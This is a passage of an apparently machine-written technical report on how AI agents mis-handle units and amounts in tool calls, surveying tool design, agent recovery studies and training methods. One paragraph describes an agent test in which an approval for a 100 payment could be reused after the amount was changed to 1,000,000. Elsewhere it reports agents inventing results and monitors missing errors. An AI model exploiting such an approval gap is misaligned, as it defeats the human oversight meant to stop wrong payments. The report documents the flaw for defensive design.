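The tool's reply is the last chance to catch a wrong magnitude. A reply such as "Refunded $4,200.00 (four thousand two hundred US dollars) on order A-1042" states the unit, whereas `"amount": 4200` leaves the agent to work it out again, and it may repeat its mistake. Writing the amount in words also helps prevent confusion between decimal and thousands separators, since nobody can read "four thousand two hundred" as 4.2.

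The tool should generate this sentence from the number it is about to send to the payment company. If the tool repeats the agent's description of the refund instead, the sentence will show "$42" no matter what amount is sent.

Error messages can do the same job. When Monid's validator rejected a call, its message named the faulty parameter and listed the accepted values. The companies' own rejections said only that the input was invalid, so an agent couldn't tell what to fix. For an amount, tianpan.co suggests a message that states the unit, shows what the number would do and names the likely confusion. Its sample message flags 4200 in `amount_cents` as a possible confusion of dollars with cents, because the call would refund $42.00 when the customer requested $42. But 4200 cents is $42, so the flagged call is correct. A tool that converts both amounts to the same unit before comparing them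 would avoid this error.

A clear reply from the tool may still let someone correct a mistaken card refund, but it comes too late for a crypto transfer or a deletion. For those, the tool has to show a preview first and act only when the agent or a person confirms. Even then, whether an agent notices a wrong amount depends on how it responds to warnings.

The confirmation also has to apply to the amount in the preview. While designing the loan experiment, Arslan found that his own system didn't ensure this, because it tied a person's approval to a payment attempt rather than to the amount. In a test, an agent could ask for approval of 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 while the person was deciding, and then use the approval for the larger sum. Arslan's first fix left five ways around it. A tool can avoid part of this problem by storing the previewed payment under a reference number. The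 agent then confirms by sending back only that number, so it doesn't have to write the amount again.

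## What prompting, feedback and training change

A check in the tool works regardless of how well the model handles numbers, but it would also help if the model wrote fewer wrong amounts or corrected them afterwards. The most direct evidence is about prompts. Two worked examples helped models with German and other number formats much more than naming the separators did, although the tests used sums, not tool calls. Research on repair and training mostly deals with other mistakes, such as a wrong city or a forgotten step, so we have to infer what it means for mistakes with cents or milliseconds.

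### When the tool runs with a wrong argument

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested whether agents using simulated weather, calendar and medical tools recover after a tool has acted on a wrong value. After the model wrote its first tool call, the software replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London or a date 180 days off. The agent then saw the reply to the altered call and continued. Something similar seems to have happened in the Alma app, where the model's timeout was right but the software around it used the wrong unit.

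Each model did the same tasks with and without the replacement, and a program checked the executed arguments and the figures in the answer. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%.

| Model | Errors without replacement | Errors with replacement | Solved tasks that the replacement spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.1% | 89.1% | 67 of 82 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 42.3% | 75.4% | 65 of 101 |
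| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 62.3% | 71 of 123 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.7% | 58.3% | 56 of 116 |
| o3-mini | 22.9% | 57.1% | 12 of 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.9% | 69.7% | 13 of 58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.9% | 95.4% | 2 of 9 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini look robust only because the wrong value rarely reached a tool. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and GPT-4o mini ran none in 95. In the 376 pairs where the altered run went through without a rejected call, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

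An earlier version of the paper gave separate rates for rejecting the wrong value and recovering from it. Gurram withdrew them because the apparent rejections mostly showed whether a model had called a tool at all. The outcomes still give some evidence about recovery. In 157 of the 286 spoiled tasks, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In most of the others, it left the task unfinished, refused to answer or invented a result.

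Three language models that judged the same runs put the increase in errors at only 2.5 percentage points. They compared each answer with a description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they couldn't tell whether the temperatures belonged to another city. A judge that reads only "I have refunded your $42" would miss a $4,200 payment for the same reason. A simple monitor that stopped agents after repeated tool errors didn't help either. It reacted to 3.2% of the altered runs and 3.5% of the unaltered ones, because the altered calls ran normally.

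None of the replaced values was an amount or a unit. The models are also old, and leaving the tools' schemas out of their prompts caused separate errors. Still, an agent that confuses dollars with cents may have less chance of noticing the error than these agents had. They had asked about London and could have noticed a reply about Manchester, but an agent that writes 42 for $42 in a field that expects cents, and gets 42 back, sees no contradiction.

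### Telling the agent to look again

*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on tasks from nine e-commerce workflows, such as recommending products or summarising a live sales broadcast. The agent takes over a half-finished task and sees a record of the earlier steps. Each record has a correct version, a version with a plausible wrong value, and a version showing that a tool failed. The agent can always recover, because repeating the recorded call that produced the value returns the correct one.

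The models completed 72–83% of the tasks when the record was correct, 51–56% when there was a visible failure, and 28–40% when there was a silent error. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the silent errors and GLM-5.2 did worst.

The agents noticed and tried to deal with a silent error in only 21–34% of runs. When they noticed the problem, they completed 66% of the tasks if they called the original tool again and 39% if they didn't.

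Of the 167 wrong values, 32 were numbers moved to a neighbouring plausible range. In one case the two values were average viewing times of 64 and 77 seconds, a factor of 1.2 apart. Agents noticed these errors more often than any other kind (34%) but completed only 22% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues left out numbers that were plainly out of range, so this isn't a test of unit errors. A hundredfold error might stand out more, but only if the agent knows roughly what to expect.

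In one printed run, a model corrected an error and later discarded the correction. The record gave the start and end of a broadcast as timestamps, both 140 seconds too late. Both had the usual ten digits, so counting digits wouldn't have revealed the error. Qwen3.6-35B repeated the call after an unrelated error and got the correct times. Several steps later, it replaced them with a ten-minute window of its own and gave the wrong answer.

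Zhang and colleagues then tried an extra instruction, the State Checker, which told the agent to treat every tool result as unreliable and consider whether to verify it before using it. They tested it with three models on 81 of the wrong values. All three noticed more errors and repeated more calls, and GLM-5.2 called the original tool more than three times as often. But the share of completed tasks rose only modestly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

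An instruction to double-check would probably help even less with a unit error. In these tests, a second call returned a different, correct value, but a tool that reports a balance of 1000 cents will return 1000 again, and the agent may misread it again. Repeating a payment to check it could also pay the customer twice, so the agent needs a separate read-only tool to check the transaction.

The models did better when the tool reported a failure, which supports building tools that reject a suspicious amount and explain why. A very small model may not benefit, though. In a run printed in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), Qwen2.5-0.5B correctly converted 88 km to 54.6806 miles but wrote the result into the next call as `str(54.6806)`, which the tool rejected. The model sent the identical call four more times. In another version of the setup, it changed the decimal point to a comma on its second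 attempt.

### Training an agent to recover

In Li and Cai's case, the agent that entered a 20,000-yuan allowance as dollars corrected the limit to $2,857.14 in its next step. This is the most direct evidence of recovery from a currency error. The repair was easier than most because the agent received the converted figure alongside the wrong one, and because setting a new limit replaces the old one, whereas a payment would already have left the account. The correction didn't make the agent careful in general. The user next asked for a flight costing no more than $2,500, and the agent said the cost was within the allowable range even though the booking reply gave no price.

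The example illustrates a training method called ReflectPO. Li and Cai have the model attempt each training task eight times in a simulated environment. Their software looks for points where attempts with the same beginning took different paths and ended with different scores, and for loops in which the agent repeated itself. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes a hint for such a point. The software then restores the environment to that point, and the agent continues with the hint.

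In one training task, the agent searched a pharmacy's catalogue for a dosage of "850mg tablet" and found nothing, because the catalogue stored "850mg" and "tablet" in separate fields. A hint suggested searching by name to see how the dosages were written. The agent then found the medicine, and its score for the task rose from 0.357 to 0.393.

The steps that the agent takes after a hint receive a training signal based on this improvement:

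signal = (score with the hint − score of the original attempt) / σ

Here σ measures how much scores differ between the branches in the current batch, and the result stays between −1 and 1. A positive signal makes the model more likely to take those steps again. The software removes the hint from the text before this update, so the model learns to make the correction without the hint.

ReflectPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score on two tool-use benchmarks from 39.6 to 45.4, and Qwen3-4B's from 33.2 to 36.6. The best competing method reached 42.8 and 35.3. Error recovery improved less. Qwen3-8B originally repaired 19% of its faulty steps, and another training method left that share nearly unchanged. With ReflectPO the share was 2.5 percentage points higher than with that method, so about four in five faulty steps still went unrepaired. Much of the gain in scores must therefore have come from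 making fewer errors.

Li and Cai sorted the errors into five broad groups, none of which is specific to units or currencies. They also don't show how the untrained model handled the yuan task, so although the example proves that a small model can make such a repair, we can't tell whether the training made it more likely.

### Learning from pairs of right and wrong calls

Training on correct answers alone made models better at handling long numbers and Ethereum transactions, but its examples don't include the plausible mistakes a model should avoid. Direct preference optimisation includes them by training on pairs of responses to the same request, making the better response more likely relative to the worse one.

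In *TOUMAII*, Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) built about 4.5 million such pairs for tool calls. They took the correct calls from an existing collection and had six small models answer the same requests. When a model's answer differed measurably from the correct call, they used it as the wrong half of a pair. Some of these wrong answers contained no tool call, while others had a single wrong argument.

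Pötzsch and colleagues illustrate a subtle error with a request for the price of Bitcoin. The tool's default currency is "usd", and the wrong call has "USD". A strict tool might reject the call, but the currency is right, so the error doesn't change the size of the number. Some of the 4.5 million pairs may contain real unit errors, since small models probably make them, but the paper doesn't count these errors.

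They also scored each wrong call on how closely it matched the right one. The "USD" call got 0.79 out of 1, as did a weather request for "Lisbon" made after the tool had reported that it didn't know a city by that name, when the right call used "Lisboa". The score depends on which names and values match, so if the right refund is 42, refunds of 43 and 4200 would apparently score the same. Using this score as a reward would train the model to treat a hundredfold error like a small one.

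To test the data, they trained Granite 4.1 3B, a small model from IBM, four separate times on up to 50,000 pairs each. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the results were mixed:

| Part of the test | Before training | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 76.5% | 77.6% |
| Memory | 33.6% | 34.7% |
| Several turns | 23.0% | 21.2% |
| Recognising that no tool fits | 76.0% | 67.5% |
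| Overall | 37.8% | 37.0% |

The model became more willing to call a tool even when none was suitable, probably because the pairs included no cases in which the right response was not to call one. For an agent that moves money, one extra point of accuracy would not justify that risk. Including such cases could fix the problem, and the same method could also target unit errors. For example, a pair might contain 4200 and 42 as the amount for the same $42 refund, with a tool description that specifies cents.

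### One text token for each number

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, changed how a model represents numbers. Their BitTokens turn each number into a single text token, built from the 64 bits that a computer uses to store it in floating-point format. One bit holds the sign, 11 hold the exponent and 52 hold the fraction:

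42 = 1.3125 × 2⁵

4200 = 1.025390625 × 2¹²

The exponent mostly determines the number's size, so the model has no row of zeros to miscount. It can still get an exponent bit wrong, which changes the number by a factor of 2, 4, 16, 256 or more, depending on the bit. The training penalty doesn't reflect the size of the error, because it gives every bit the same weight. For instance, if the right answer is 7 (0111 in binary), a model that leans towards 8 (1000) gets a larger penalty than one that leans towards 3 (0011), although 8 is closer.

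Kreitner and colleagues trained small models from scratch with BitTokens and with four other ways of writing numbers. The BitTokens models were nearly perfect at comparing, adding, multiplying and dividing, and did best overall. Models that wrote one digit or three digits at a time were better at calculating averages, perhaps because they could work out the answer in stages. All the models struggled with powers and standard deviations.

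This evidence is the least direct, since the experiments involved no tool calls or units. A model that multiplies 42 by 100 correctly every time can still send the wrong amount if it misidentifies whether the tool takes cents. BitTokens could also make some format errors harder to correct. Software has to find each number in the text and convert it to a value before the model processes it, and Kreitner and colleagues leave open how the software should handle different notations. If it interprets "1.500 Euro" as one and a half, the model receives 1.5 and may have no indication that the customer wrote three digits after the point.

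The encoding also keeps only 15 to 17 significant digits, so it would round long order numbers much as JavaScript does.

### Varying the unit during training

A model trained only on refunds in cents may learn to add two zeros to every refund instead of reading the unit. Varying the unit in training would prevent this, but no published work seems to do this with otherwise identical tools.

In the closest study, *AgentRobustBench* (2026), Zhou, Yuan and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 4,000 tool-use examples to which they had added typos, reworded descriptions, decoy tools and misleading labels. They borrowed the idea from robotics, where engineers vary friction, lighting and other conditions in a simulator so that the robot is more likely to cope with the real world. The model's accuracy on clean requests stayed at about 64%. It also handled timeouts and other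 failures while a tool was running better than a model trained on clean examples, regaining about 27% of the accuracy that model lost to them, even though the training had deliberately left such failures out.

So variation in training can help a model with problems it has never seen. But Zhou and colleagues reworded descriptions without changing their meaning, so the correct arguments stayed the same. *AdaReasoner* (2026) describes a related method for models that work with images, which randomises the names of tools and arguments so that the model has to rely on their descriptions. This might also help with units, which are often given only in the description. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) renames and merges tools to test whether trained agents adapt, again without changing what a call does.

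Any such training would need a test on unfamiliar units. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to find wrong numbers and units in manuals for farm machinery. The model mostly learned to spot the kinds of change it had seen in training, rather than to compare numbers and units in general. A rule-based program found every planted number and unit error but raised false alarms on 38% of edits that left the meaning unchanged, including every added thousands separator.

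*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason why such skills don't carry over. When models compared quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, their errors fitted rough cues about the numbers and units better than exact conversion to a common unit. A model could learn cues for cents and milliseconds in training and still fail with a unit it had rarely seen.

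*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) provides a precedent for scoring such a test by the size of the error, as it separates answers wrong by an exact power of ten from other wrong answers. When models had to answer in scientific notation, only 2 of 5,000 answers were wrong by an exact power of ten. Most of the apparent failures came from a strict parser, and a more tolerant one raised Mistral Small 4's score from 0.5% to 99.6%. On unit conversions, though, the model scored only 70% even with the tolerant parser. In its wrong answers, it seemed to give the number for a smaller unit, such as centimetres, as if it were in the larger unit.

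The missing experiment could look like this. It is a proposal, and nobody appears to have run it:

- **Training:** one group of models practises ordinary requests, such as refunding $42 or setting a ten-minute timeout, with tools whose unit changes at random. The schema states the unit each time, so the right argument for the refund is sometimes 42 and sometimes 4200. A control group practises the same requests with fixed units.
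- **Test:** both groups then use tools with units that neither has practised, such as thousandths of a dinar or microseconds.
- **Score:** the researchers report the distribution of log₁₀ r for each group, with rejected calls counted separately.

If the first group made fewer large errors with the new units, it would have learned to read the unit from the schema. If it improved only with the units it had practised, developers would need to train for each unit separately or leave the conversion to a program.
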